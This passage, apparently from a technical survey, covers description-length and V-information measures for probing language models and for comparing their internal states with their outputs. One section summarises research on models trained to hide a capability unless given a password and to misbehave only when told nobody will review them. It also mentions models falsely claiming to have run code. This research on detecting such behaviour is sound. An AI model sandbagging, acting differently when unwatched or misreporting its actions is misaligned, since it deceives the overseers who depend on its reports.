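Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss, ε, and measure what it costs to learn a predictor that reaches it. Let Lᵢ be the expected log loss on the i-th label for a probe trained on the labels before it. The *surplus description length* (SDL) is

SDL(ε) = Σ_{i=1}^∞ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

This is the number of extra bits the online code uses, compared with a fixed predictor whose loss is ε, before the probe matches that predictor's loss. A simpler measure, the *ε-sample complexity*, is the smallest number of training labels that brings the probe's expected loss down to ε.

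The lowest loss that either probe reaches is 0.5 bits. At ε = 0.5, the surplus is therefore the part of the online code that Voita and Titov assign to the probe, which is 100 bits for A and 175 for B. With 10,000 labels, the total and the amount we subtract both grow by 4,500 bits, so the surplus doesn't change. Both probes first reach 0.5 bits after training on 400 labels, so their ε-sample complexity is the same. At ε = 0.6, however, A has a sample complexity of 200 labels and a surplus of 60 bits, while B has a sample complexity of 400 labels and a surplus of 135 bits. Neither probe reaches a loss of 0.4 bits, so at ε = 0.4 a researcher could report only lower bounds.

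Choosing ε therefore means deciding what counts as having learned the task. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available data and setting ε to its loss on held-out items.

They tested how much dataset size matters on the part-of-speech task that Voita and Titov had used with ELMo. Their code lengths are in nats.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
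| Online code, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Online code, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL at ε = 0.1 | more than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

The layer that ignores context has the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with the full set. SDL can't rank the layers on the small set either, but it makes the problem visible, because no probe has reached the target loss and so all three values are only lower bounds.

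The ranking also changed with the amount of data for images of handwritten digits. With 60 images, the features of a network trained to compress such images gave the shortest code. With 31,936 images, the features of a network trained to classify photographs gave a code less than half as long as the compression network's. Many datasets for testing what language models know have around a thousand items, so a ranking by raw code length could easily change if someone collected more.

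### Excess description length

Researchers who fine-tune a language model seldom know the best achievable loss, and they may have too little data to reach a target chosen in advance. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues replace the target with the loss that the trained model actually reaches. *Excess description length* (EDL) is

EDL = Σ_{i=1}^n ℓᵢ − n × L_test

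Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i before the model has trained on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out items. The final model may have gone through the training data many times, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

Let L* be the best achievable loss. The surplus on n labels is Σℓᵢ − nL*, and EDL is lower than this by n × (L_test − L*). EDL therefore can't exceed the surplus, apart from sampling error in the test loss, and the two are equal when the final model's test loss is L*.

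EDL is easier to compute than SDL, but it still depends on the size of the dataset. The values for A and B follow from the losses in the earlier example:

| Training labels | EDL with A (bits) | EDL with B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 200 | 60 | 15 |
| 400 | 100 | 175 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 175 |

After 200 labels, A has the higher EDL because its probe has learned more, but after 400, B has the higher EDL because its probe took longer to learn the same amount. A high EDL can therefore come from fast or slow learning, and we need the loss at each point to tell which.

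Divided by n, EDL is the average loss during the first pass minus the final test loss. EDL's expected value can't be negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new items, a condition that Donoway and colleagues call *population-monotonic* training. Training can violate this condition if the learning rate is too high or the model overfits. Suppose a model loses 1 bit on each of 1,000 coin-flip labels in the first pass, then memorises them and becomes 90 percent confident in its predictions on new items. Half of those predictions are wrong, so its final test loss is 1.74 bits per item and the EDL is about −740 bits. A negative EDL shows that training made the model worse at predicting new labels, though it isn't the length of any code.

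### Four simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use small theoretical models to show how EDL behaves. In the first, the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, so there is nothing to learn and the expected EDL is zero. They say this holds however much effort goes into training, but the −740 bits above show that it holds only if the model doesn't overfit. The model must also start with probabilities that match how common each label is, or learning those frequencies will make EDL positive. EDL is near zero too when a model already predicts every label perfectly. The test loss distinguishes this case from the first, because it is low here and high when the labels are random.

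The second case is a single decisive example. A learner considers eight rules equally likely. For the first input, one rule predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 3 bits because the learner gave it probability 1/8, and only one rule remains possible. Every later label then takes 0 bits, so the EDL of this one example is 3 bits.

A surprising yes/no label can therefore take more than 1 bit to encode, but the expected length is only 0.54 bits because a "no" takes just 0.19. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to explain the effect by claiming that a label can have more mutual information with the rule than the label has entropy. Their conclusion about elicitation doesn't depend on that claim. If one of the eight rules is right, the learner needs at most 3 bits more than that rule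 would need to encode the labels, however many there are. If pre-training has left a language model with only a few likely ways to respond to a prompt, a handful of bits can select the right one.

In the third case, a rule applies only to rare inputs. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1 percent of the inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. The average can therefore hide complete mastery of a rare subject, so a claim about that subject needs its own test set. Rarity does not reduce the total number of surplus bits the learner loses before it finds the rule. If it loses 20 surplus bits on items from that subject, it loses the same 20 when those items are scattered among a hundred times as many others.

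In the last case, the examples teach the model only the answer format. A model may already be able to tell whether a statement is true but give most of its probability to full-sentence replies. If it gives the words "true" and "false" a combined probability of 1/16, the first label takes 4 more bits to encode than it would if the model could output only those two words. A few examples remove these extra bits without teaching the model any facts. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or normalising the outputs, so that learning the format isn't counted as learning the task.

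### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Elicitation* means bringing out a capability that a model already has, and *teaching* means giving it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues first studied elicitation by limiting how many parameters fine-tuning could change, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 percent of the gap. The recovered share followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several model families, sizes and task types.

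At 16 bits per parameter, 100 trained parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Someone with the original model and a list of the trained parameters could reproduce the fine-tuned model from a message of that length. The message is too short to contain the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, but it could contain a change of format or a short new rule. We can't tell from the recovered share of performance which of these the training supplied.

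*Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information learned from the examples instead. When a model already had a capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, which previews these experiments, lists the models as Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

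EDL per token also fell steadily as the dataset grew in elicitation, but rose before it fell in teaching. Donoway and colleagues illustrate the rise with a task made up of separate concepts, where each example shows one at random and the learner predicts a concept well after seeing it. EDL per example peaks after about 1.8 times as many examples as there are concepts. With 100 concepts, the peak comes after 179 examples, when the learner has seen about 83 of the concepts.

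This pattern can't identify teaching by itself. In the example of A and B, EDL per label with A rises from 0.2 bits to 0.3, then falls to 0.25 and 0.1, though we assumed nothing about what the model held. A steady decline only means that the loss falls fastest at the start, which could happen with any task that is easy enough to learn.

An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how it learned the target task. This reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the learning pattern from teaching to elicitation. The target task was the same in both conditions, so the change must come from what the model had learned beforehand. As a further check, the researchers randomly permuted the labels, which brought EDL close to zero.

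Elicitation and teaching also differed in when LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, fell behind full fine-tuning. In elicitation, this happened when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter, but in teaching, only above 1 bit per parameter. With a million trainable parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million bits in teaching. The lower threshold is probably not a limit on storage, since the same number of parameters stored far more in teaching. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open.

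### Does "few bits sufficed" mean "it already knew"?

When a model learns something quickly, researchers often infer that it already had the knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It concludes that the most natural explanation is that the capability was already in the pre-trained weights. This is plausible, but 1,000 samples may hold a lot of information. If each sample were a solution of 1,000 tokens, and encoding each token took half a bit more than it would with the final model, the EDL would be 500,000 bits.

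Researchers sometimes know that a capability was already present. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A talk about this work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, reports that eight examples were enough to restore most of the hidden performance on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Restoring performance on the multiple-choice test MMLU took more examples, each of which supplies only about one token of information. So a few examples can be enough to elicit an ability that a model holds, at least when training has deliberately hidden it. To infer that an ability learned from a few examples was already there, we would also have to know that teaching a model an ability it lacks takes many examples.

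In the parity example, 100 bits are enough to learn a rule that gives the correct label for all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, even though the representation is the raw input and no model has computed anything in advance. The reader learns quickly because it is limited to parities from the start and only has to learn from the labels which parity is correct.

An exact Bayesian learner that gives a rule prior probability 2⁻ˢ needs at most S bits more to encode the labels than someone who already uses that rule. A small surplus is therefore evidence that the learner gave a good rule high prior probability, given this representation. The model may have already computed the answer, or a short rule may connect the label to something else in the representation, such as a telltale word or the digits of a sum. If fine-tuning changes the model itself, a small surplus could also mean that the model had learned every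 step of a procedure but not how to combine them.

A better test compares the model with one that lacks the property, using the same examples and training for both. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this for behaviours. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. One version, for example, left out obvious risks. Each version had a control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls.

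Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they trained only 5 percent of the parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control. With too few parameters neither model learned anything, and with too many both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared. The range that worked was 3 to 10 percent for most behaviours, but 10 to 50 percent for leaving tasks unfinished.

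They also compared different behaviours in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When 5 percent of the parameters were trained, the score for false claims about code was 64 percent of the score from full training, and the scores for the other two behaviours were zero.

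These experiments support the idea behind elicitation measures, but they also show why no fixed number of bits or parameters can separate elicitation from teaching. The number needed also depends on how difficult the task is. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that a small image model needed more trainable dimensions for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has 10, although the model was almost the same size in both cases. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also study how strongly models tend towards behaviours that all of them can produce, so their results may not carry over to factual knowledge.

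For a probe, the corresponding comparison keeps the labels and the learner but replaces the representation with features of the text, or with the states of a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the surplus is just as small with the replacement, quick learning is not evidence that the trained model had already worked out the label. If the surplus is much larger with the replacement, something in the trained model's states made the label easier to learn, though it could be a helpful intermediate result rather than the label itself.

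### What a small probe cannot memorise

Researchers sometimes argue that a probe is too small to have learned the task by itself. A counting argument makes this precise for memorisation. If b bits are enough to describe any probe of a given type, there are at most 2ᵇ such probes, so they can produce at most 2ᵇ of the 2ⁿ possible sets of yes/no labels for n fixed items. If the labels are fair coin flips, the probability that at least one of these probes gets all of them right is at most 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ.

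Allowing 10 percent errors raises this limit to about 2^(b − 0.53n). A probe with 100 weights of 16 bits each has b = 1,600. For 10,000 labels, the probability that such a probe can reach 90 percent accuracy is at most 2⁻³⁷¹⁰, so it can't have memorised them.

The probes in most studies are too large for this argument. A linear yes/no probe on a state with 4,000 numbers has at least 64,000 bits of weights at the same precision, so with 1,000 labels the limit is far above 1 and rules nothing out. Such a probe can fit any set of labels for 1,000 linearly independent vectors. Testing on new items guards more directly against memorisation, provided the new items don't repeat words or names whose labels the probe could have stored.

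Neither safeguard excludes a probe that has learned a rule. The parity rule takes only 100 bits to describe, so even the tiny probe above has room for rules of that length, and a rule also works on new items. Zhang and colleagues rely on the size argument for their probe on Qwen2.5-7B, arguing that their reasoning tasks are complex enough for it to hold. But the probe only needs a rule that predicts the labels well, and the shortest such rule may be much simpler than the reasoning the tasks were designed to require. This could explain why their probe did well above chance on some of the tasks even with a randomly initialised model.

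### Epiplexity

V-information limits the reader to a set of functions, and description lengths depend on a learner. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer by running time instead. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that a time-limited observer can extract, while time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

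The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a short program produces it but no fast program can predict it without the secret seed. Computation can also create epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules applied to a grid of cells produce moving patterns. An observer with enough time could simulate every cell, but a more limited one has to learn how the patterns behave.

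A quick way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and take the area under its loss curve above the final loss. EDL uses nearly the same calculation, but it concerns labels given their inputs, and its value depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Epiplexity concerns all the learnable structure in a dataset, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't depend on whether that structure is relevant to any task. A collection of internal states could have high epiplexity because it reflects grammar, topic and style, even if none of these helped predict whether a statement is true.

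We could try to adapt the definition by letting the programs read a representation and predict only the labels. The epiplexity would then be the length of the best fast program. It would be small if a single unit contained the answer, because a program that reads one unit is short. It would be just as small if the representation were useless, because the best program would ignore it and always predict the label frequencies. Only the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits still needed to encode the labels with that program, would distinguish the two cases.

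## Putting internal states and outputs on the same scale

To show that a model knows more than it outputs, we must measure its internal state and output in the same units and on the same items. The result depends on what we count as the output.

### What counts as the output

A language model's *final state* R is a vector of d numbers at the last token of the prompt, taken after the last normalisation and immediately before the model computes its logits. This definition follows *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The model multiplies R by its output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one logit per token. This fixed map from the final state to logits is the model's *native readout*. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model picks a token.

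People use "the output" for several stages of this process:

- The sampled text is what a user sees. It is partly random, unless the model always picks the most likely token.
- The top answer, Ŷ, is whichever of the possible answers has the highest logit.
- The candidate logits, S, are the model's raw scores for the possible answers, before it chooses one.
- The full token distribution gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

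How much information a model's output carries about a label depends on how the output is read. Suppose a yes/no label is balanced and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every item. Its top answer is always right, so it carries 1 bit about the label. A single sampled answer is right 60 percent of the time and carries 0.03 bits. If we score the probabilities themselves by log loss, they save 0.26 bits compared with a 50/50 guess.

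*What do your logits know?* shows that how much information we find in a model's output can depend heavily on how many logits we include. Vision-language models were shown pictures of simple objects, some distorted by one of three kinds of noise, and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the "yes" and "no" logits for Qwen3-VL-8B's one-word reply identified the kind of noise 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 72 percent with the logits for every spelling of "yes" and "no", 90 percent with the top 30 to 40 logits, and 100 percent with the best hidden layer.

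With the full vocabulary, there is a mathematical reason why so little is missing. Write ℓ for the vector of all the logits, so that ℓ = WR. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so W has many more rows than columns. If no column of W is a combination of the others (W then has *full column rank*), anyone who has W can recover the final state exactly:

R = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀℓ

The full logits and the final state then determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with every label. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) assume full rank for convenience, but their measurements support it. They collected outputs from models whose d is public and found that the variation dropped clearly after d independent directions. If W had a lower rank, the drop would have come earlier. They also used this pattern to estimate that OpenAI's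 gpt-3.5-turbo had a final state of 4,096 numbers. In such a model, about 4,096 suitably chosen logits are enough to calculate the logits for the rest of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

Turning logits into probabilities loses very little information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant. This loses information about R only if some change in R would raise all the logits equally, and then only along one of R's d directions. Rounding could lose more, and many commercial interfaces return only the top 20 tokens. But with exact arithmetic and the whole distribution, almost no Shannon information can be lost between the final state and the output. A claim that the output lacks information the final state has must therefore be about a narrower output, such as the candidate logits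 or the chosen answer.

### A wrong answer with the right information behind it

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, arrange three of these stages in order. Let Y be the correct answer. The model computes S from R, and Ŷ from S. By the data processing inequality, the remaining uncertainty about Y can only stay the same or grow along the way:

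H(Y | R) ≤ H(Y | S) ≤ H(Y | Ŷ)

The difference between the first two terms is the information that R adds for someone who already has S:

I(Y; R | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | R)

By definition, the left side is H(Y | S) − H(Y | R, S). Since S is a function of R, conditioning on both is the same as conditioning on R alone, so the last term is H(Y | R).

Many probing studies compare a probe on R with the chosen answer Ŷ. When the probe is right and the answer is wrong, that doesn't necessarily mean information was lost between R and the logits, as a simple example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state is a single number equal to Y. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Y − 2.

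| Correct answer | Final state | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the final state gets all of those cases right. The logit for answer 1 also identifies the label, because it is −1 when the correct answer is 1 and −2 otherwise. H(Y | R) and H(Y | S) are therefore both zero, while H(Y | Ŷ) is 1 bit. The logits keep all the information about the label, and the whole bit is lost when the model picks the highest logit. Adding 1.5 to the logit for answer 1 would make this model right every time.

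Probe accuracy on errors is a weak measure for another reason. All the errors in the example have the same correct answer, so a probe that ignored the state and always predicted 1 would also be right on every error. More generally, if you know that an answer to a yes/no question is wrong, you know the correct answer, so a decoder trained only on errors could learn to reverse the model's answers. Researchers should therefore train decoders on all items and separate right from wrong answers only when analyzing the test results.

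Ravulapalli and Chadha propose a better test. If the candidate logits, S, contain all the information that R contains about the label, the best possible decoder of S has the same expected log loss as the best possible decoder of R. Researchers can fit a decoder to each on the same items and compare the losses. A reproducibly lower loss for the decoder of R would be evidence that the logits lack some of this information, provided the difference isn't due to decoder capacity or sample size.

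### The choice of reader can decide which side wins

Because this test uses fitted decoders rather than ideal predictors, it compares two amounts of V-information, and the result depends on V. In one common setup, we know the sign of the difference before collecting any data.

The candidate logits are a linear function of the final state: S = W_C R, where W_C contains only the rows of W for the candidates. A linear reader of S computes AS + b, with some matrix A and intercepts b, and applies a softmax. But

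AS + b = (AW_C)R + b

so a linear reader of R with the matrix AW_C makes exactly the same predictions. Every linear reader of S has such a twin, and there may be many linear readers of R that have no counterpart for S. By the monotonicity result of Xu and colleagues, a larger set of readers can't have a higher lowest loss. The entropy of the label is the same on both sides, so

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(S → Y) ≥ 0

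When a linear probe on the final state beats a linear decoder of the candidate logits, only the size of the difference is informative. If S contained the full logit vector and W had full column rank, the two sets of readers would be identical and the true difference would be zero.

Estimates of the difference can still be negative, as some of Ravulapalli and Chadha's were. A decoder of R may have thousands of weights to learn, while a decoder of S has far fewer, so scarce training data reduces the performance of the decoder of R more. The inequality also applies only to the average over all items. On the model's errors alone, even the true difference can be negative, because both decoders minimise loss over the whole distribution, which may mean higher loss on those items.

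The guarantee also fails if the training procedure penalises large weights, because W may enlarge some directions in R, which lets a reader of S use them with smaller weights. It also fails if researchers replace logits with log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is a nonlinear function of R. A linear reader of the log-probabilities can use this term, but a linear reader of R can't compute it. Taking differences between the candidates' log-probabilities solves this by cancelling the normalising term.

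Many studies probe a middle layer, which can have more or less V-information than the output when the readers are linear. Suppose the middle layer holds the two raw bits from the earlier XOR example, the later layers compute their XOR, and the model answers correctly. With linear readers, the middle layer's V-information minus that of the candidate logits is −1 bit. With two-layer readers for both, the difference is zero. The output scores higher with linear readers because the later layers have computed the XOR, even though the middle layer already contained all the information needed to compute it.

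The middle layer can also score higher if later layers replace the label information with something else the model needs to predict the next token. To test whether a middle layer holds anything the candidate logits lack, it is better to give one reader both and measure conditional V-information with S as the baseline, since this quantity can't be negative.

Using different kinds of reader for R and S can also create a difference. A nonlinear probe on R and a linear decoder of S would give different results for the two raw bits even if S were an exact copy of R.

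### The probe has seen the labels

The native readout differs from a probe in another respect. For two possible answers, it compares their logits, so the only thing that matters is the sign and size of

R · (w₊ − w₋)

where w₊ and w₋ are the rows of W for the correct and the incorrect answer. As He and colleagues point out, the native readout can use only this one direction, while a probe learns its direction from the task's labels. The rows of W come from ordinary pretraining, in which each row has to serve every context where its token might appear. A researcher who compares a probe with the native readout has shown the probe the answers to several hundred similar questions and has shown the readout none.

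He et al. measured how far apart a model's internal states and outputs can be early in training, using Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. One task was to choose the correct verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which takes "are" rather than "is". After 512 of the roughly 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on the final state of Pythia-6.9B was close to perfect, while the model's own readout was at chance.

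He and colleagues also kept the state R fixed and replaced the readout W with one from another checkpoint, so any change in the answer had to come from the readout. On states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, the model's own readout chose the right verb 80 percent of the time, and the readout from the end of training did so 92.5 percent of the time. The swap required no task labels, so some of what a probe would have gained over the native readout at that step was due to an immature W. But the gain depended on the final readout's orientation. When they rotated it to match the early readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, even the best readout from any intermediate checkpoint performed at chance.

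Researchers can remove the asymmetry by training a decoder on the candidate logits with the same labels that the probe receives. This decoder measures what someone with labels could work out from the model's scores, rather than what the model outputs. We need both figures, because the difference between them shows how much of the apparent gap comes from the labels.

### A procedure with four readers

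All of this can go into a single comparison:

1. Choose the items, their labels, the possible answers and the wording of the prompts. Run the model once on each item and save both R and S from that run.
2. Divide the items into training, validation and test sets that share no names or prompt templates. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a different template for each set.
3. Fit the readers on the same training items, choose their regularisation on the validation items, and record the log loss of each one on every test item.
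4. Subtract each average loss from the entropy of the label. To estimate the uncertainty of a difference between two readers, resample the test items and keep the two losses for each item together.

For a yes/no label, let s₁ be the model's logit for "true" and s₀ its logit for "false". With two options, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Four readers are enough:

| Reader | Probability it gives to "true" | What it learns from the labels |
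|---|---|---|
| Native readout | σ(s₁ − s₀) | Nothing |
| Recalibrated readout | σ(a(s₁ − s₀) + b) | 2 numbers |
| Candidate-logit decoder | σ(a₁s₁ + a₀s₀ + b) | 3 numbers |
| State decoder | σ(u · R + b) | d + 1 numbers |

Each reader can reproduce the one above it. The recalibrated readout equals the native one when a = 1 and b = 0, and the candidate-logit decoder equals the recalibrated readout when a₁ = a and a₀ = −a. The state decoder can reproduce any candidate-logit decoder because both logits are linear functions of R. With unlimited data and perfect training, the loss therefore cannot rise from one row to the next.

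The native readout in this table ignores every token except the two answers. Otherwise, a model that tends to begin with "Well" would seem to lack information about the label. That tendency is worth reporting separately. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in which the model's top token isn't a possible answer from errors in which it picks the wrong answer. In one of the paper's settings, 35 percent of the errors made by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, were of the first kind.

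Suppose the label is balanced, so that its entropy is 1 bit, and the four readers give these results:

| Reader | Log loss (bits) | Bits saved | Gain over the previous reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native readout | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Recalibrated readout | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Candidate-logit decoder | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| State decoder | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A study that compared only the probe with the native readout would report that the model holds 0.60 bits about the label internally and expresses 0.10 bits. The intermediate readers show that this 0.50-bit gap has three different sources.

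The first 0.20 bits are a matter of *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Take all the items that receive the same prediction, and let C be the true distribution of labels among them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) sets out a standard result that splits any expected log loss into two parts:

expected log loss = E[KL(C ‖ prediction)] + E[H(C)]

The KL term is the *calibration error*, which is zero when the predictions match the frequencies. The other term, the *refinement error*, is the uncertainty that remains even then. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example where a log loss of 1.12 splits into 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement, and notes that a function from predictions to true frequencies could remove the calibration error entirely. In our example, the native loss of 0.90 bits splits into 0.20 and 0.70 if a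 and b are enough to correct the predictions. Otherwise, some calibration error remains in the 0.70, and part of it may be counted in the next step.

A model could lose these 0.20 bits by being overconfident, or by leaning towards "true" on every item. In an extreme case, the counterexample of Ravulapalli and Chadha, the native readout has a loss of 1.04 bits, slightly worse than ignoring the model, and recalibration alone can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Scores based only on how a model ranks items or answers can avoid part of this problem, but they can't measure how many bits the problem accounts for.

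The next 0.25 bits come from structure in the candidate logits that the native readout doesn't use. Suppose the logit for "true" is x + t and the logit for "false" is 2t, where x indicates whether the statement is true and t depends only on its topic. The native readout takes the difference, x − t, so the topic interferes with the answer. A decoder that subtracts only half of the "false" logit gets x alone. Recalibrating x − t can't recover x, because the topic has already affected how the items are ranked.

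*Rethinking Early Stopping* uses the term *grouping loss* for the part of the refinement error that the optimal classifier would not have. The native readout has this loss because it gives equal probabilities to statements that a better classifier would tell apart. The information needed to distinguish them is already in the model's scores for the two answers, but finding the right way to combine those scores takes labelled examples.

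Only the last 0.05 bits are available to a linear reader of the final state but not to a linear reader of the two candidate logits. They might become available to the second reader if we added the logits for "True", "yes" or "correct" to S, and with enough tokens they would have to, because the full logits determine R.

A figure this small is also hard to measure. If the difference between the two decoders' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across items, 400 independent test items give a standard error of 0.025 bits, so 0.05 bits is only two standard errors from zero. This standard error doesn't include variation from training the decoders. The state decoder has by far the most weights to learn, so the 0.05 bits may also be an underestimate.

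### Routing efficiency

Some researchers would like to express the gap as a single ratio. Karim and colleagues define *available information* as the mutual information between the correct answer and the model's internal state, and *used information* as the mutual information between the correct answer and the answer that the model ranks highest. Their *routing efficiency* is

η = I_used / I_avail = I(Y; Ŷ) / I(Y; R)

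Since the model computes its answer from its state, the data processing inequality keeps η between 0 and 1 (as long as I_avail isn't zero). Karim and colleagues interpret a value far below 1 to mean that the state encodes the answer but the output doesn't reflect it.

The prompts used to test this idea assign a word to a key, such as KEY1 = [apple], and later ask for that word. In one task, the prompt also assigns a different word to another key. In the other task, it assigns new words to the same key and then asks for the original word. Filler text separates the assignments from the question and repeats the competing word. There are about 50 possible answers, so random guessing is right about 2 percent of the time.

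Karim and colleagues estimated used information from the model's error rate. If all M answers are equally likely and the model is wrong with probability ε, a result known as *Fano's inequality* gives

I_used ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability ε. They also trained a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, tested it on the items where the model had picked a wrong candidate, and put the probe's error rate into the same formula.

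| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy (%) | Lower bound on used information (nats) | Probe's accuracy on errors (%) | Same formula for the probe (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 73.9 | 2.32 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 39.0 | 0.87 |
| One key, several words | 256 | 7.4 | 0.04 | 35.4 | 0.75 |
| One key, several words | 512 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 12.4 | 0.13 |

Karim and colleagues report no value of η, and they don't divide 0.45 by 2.32 to conclude that the model uses about 19 percent of its information. They warn that the probe's figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all the answers are equally likely, which may not be true among the errors. The two figures also describe different sets of items, since the model's accuracy covers all the prompts.

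Even if both figures were valid lower bounds for the same items, their ratio would not bound η from above or below. Suppose we know that used information is at least 1 nat and available information is at least 4 nats. The true values might be 1 and 10, which makes η 0.1, or both might be 4, which makes η 1. To show that η is low, we need an upper bound on used information, and Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound.

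The lower bound can also be far below the true value. A model could give the correct word for 13 of the 50 answers and, for the other 37, always give the next word in a fixed list of those 37. It would be right only 26 percent of the time, but anyone with the list could work out the correct word from its answer, so its used information would be ln 50, or 3.91 nats, the most any output could carry. Karim and colleagues show that their bound is exact only if the error rate is the same for every answer the model gives and all the wrong answers are equally likely. In their tasks, the tempting wrong answer is another word from the prompt, which probably reveals little about the correct one, so the true value may well be close to 0.45 nats. Measuring it directly would be difficult because a table of 50 correct answers against 50 chosen ones has 2,500 cells, and Karim and colleagues had only 800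 prompts.

A more basic problem is that the denominator, available information, is the same in every row of the table. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the state holds full information about whatever the prompt determines, including the correct word, so available information is always 3.91 nats, whatever the probe can read. Routing efficiency divides used information by this constant, so it measures only the output.

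The paper's most striking result is that, with 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Karim and colleagues attribute this to an increase in available information. But the mutual information was already at its maximum before they added the restatements, so the restatements must have made the information easier for the model to use.

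V-information avoids this problem, so we could use it to define the ratio instead. In the worked example, the state decoder saves 0.60 bits. The efficiency is then 17 percent if "used" refers to the native readout, 50 percent if it refers to the recalibrated readout, and 92 percent if it refers to the candidate-logit decoder. A model whose native readout saved 0.01 bits and whose state decoder saved 0.06 bits would also have an efficiency of 17 percent, but its gap would be 0.05 bits, a tenth of the gap in the worked example.

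## What comparisons of internal states with outputs have found

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They define knowledge relative to a method for scoring answers. For each question they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The score K is the share of pairs in which the method scores the correct answer higher:

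K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

Ties count as failures. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some method that uses its internal states has a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its token probabilities.

### Ranking answers to factual questions

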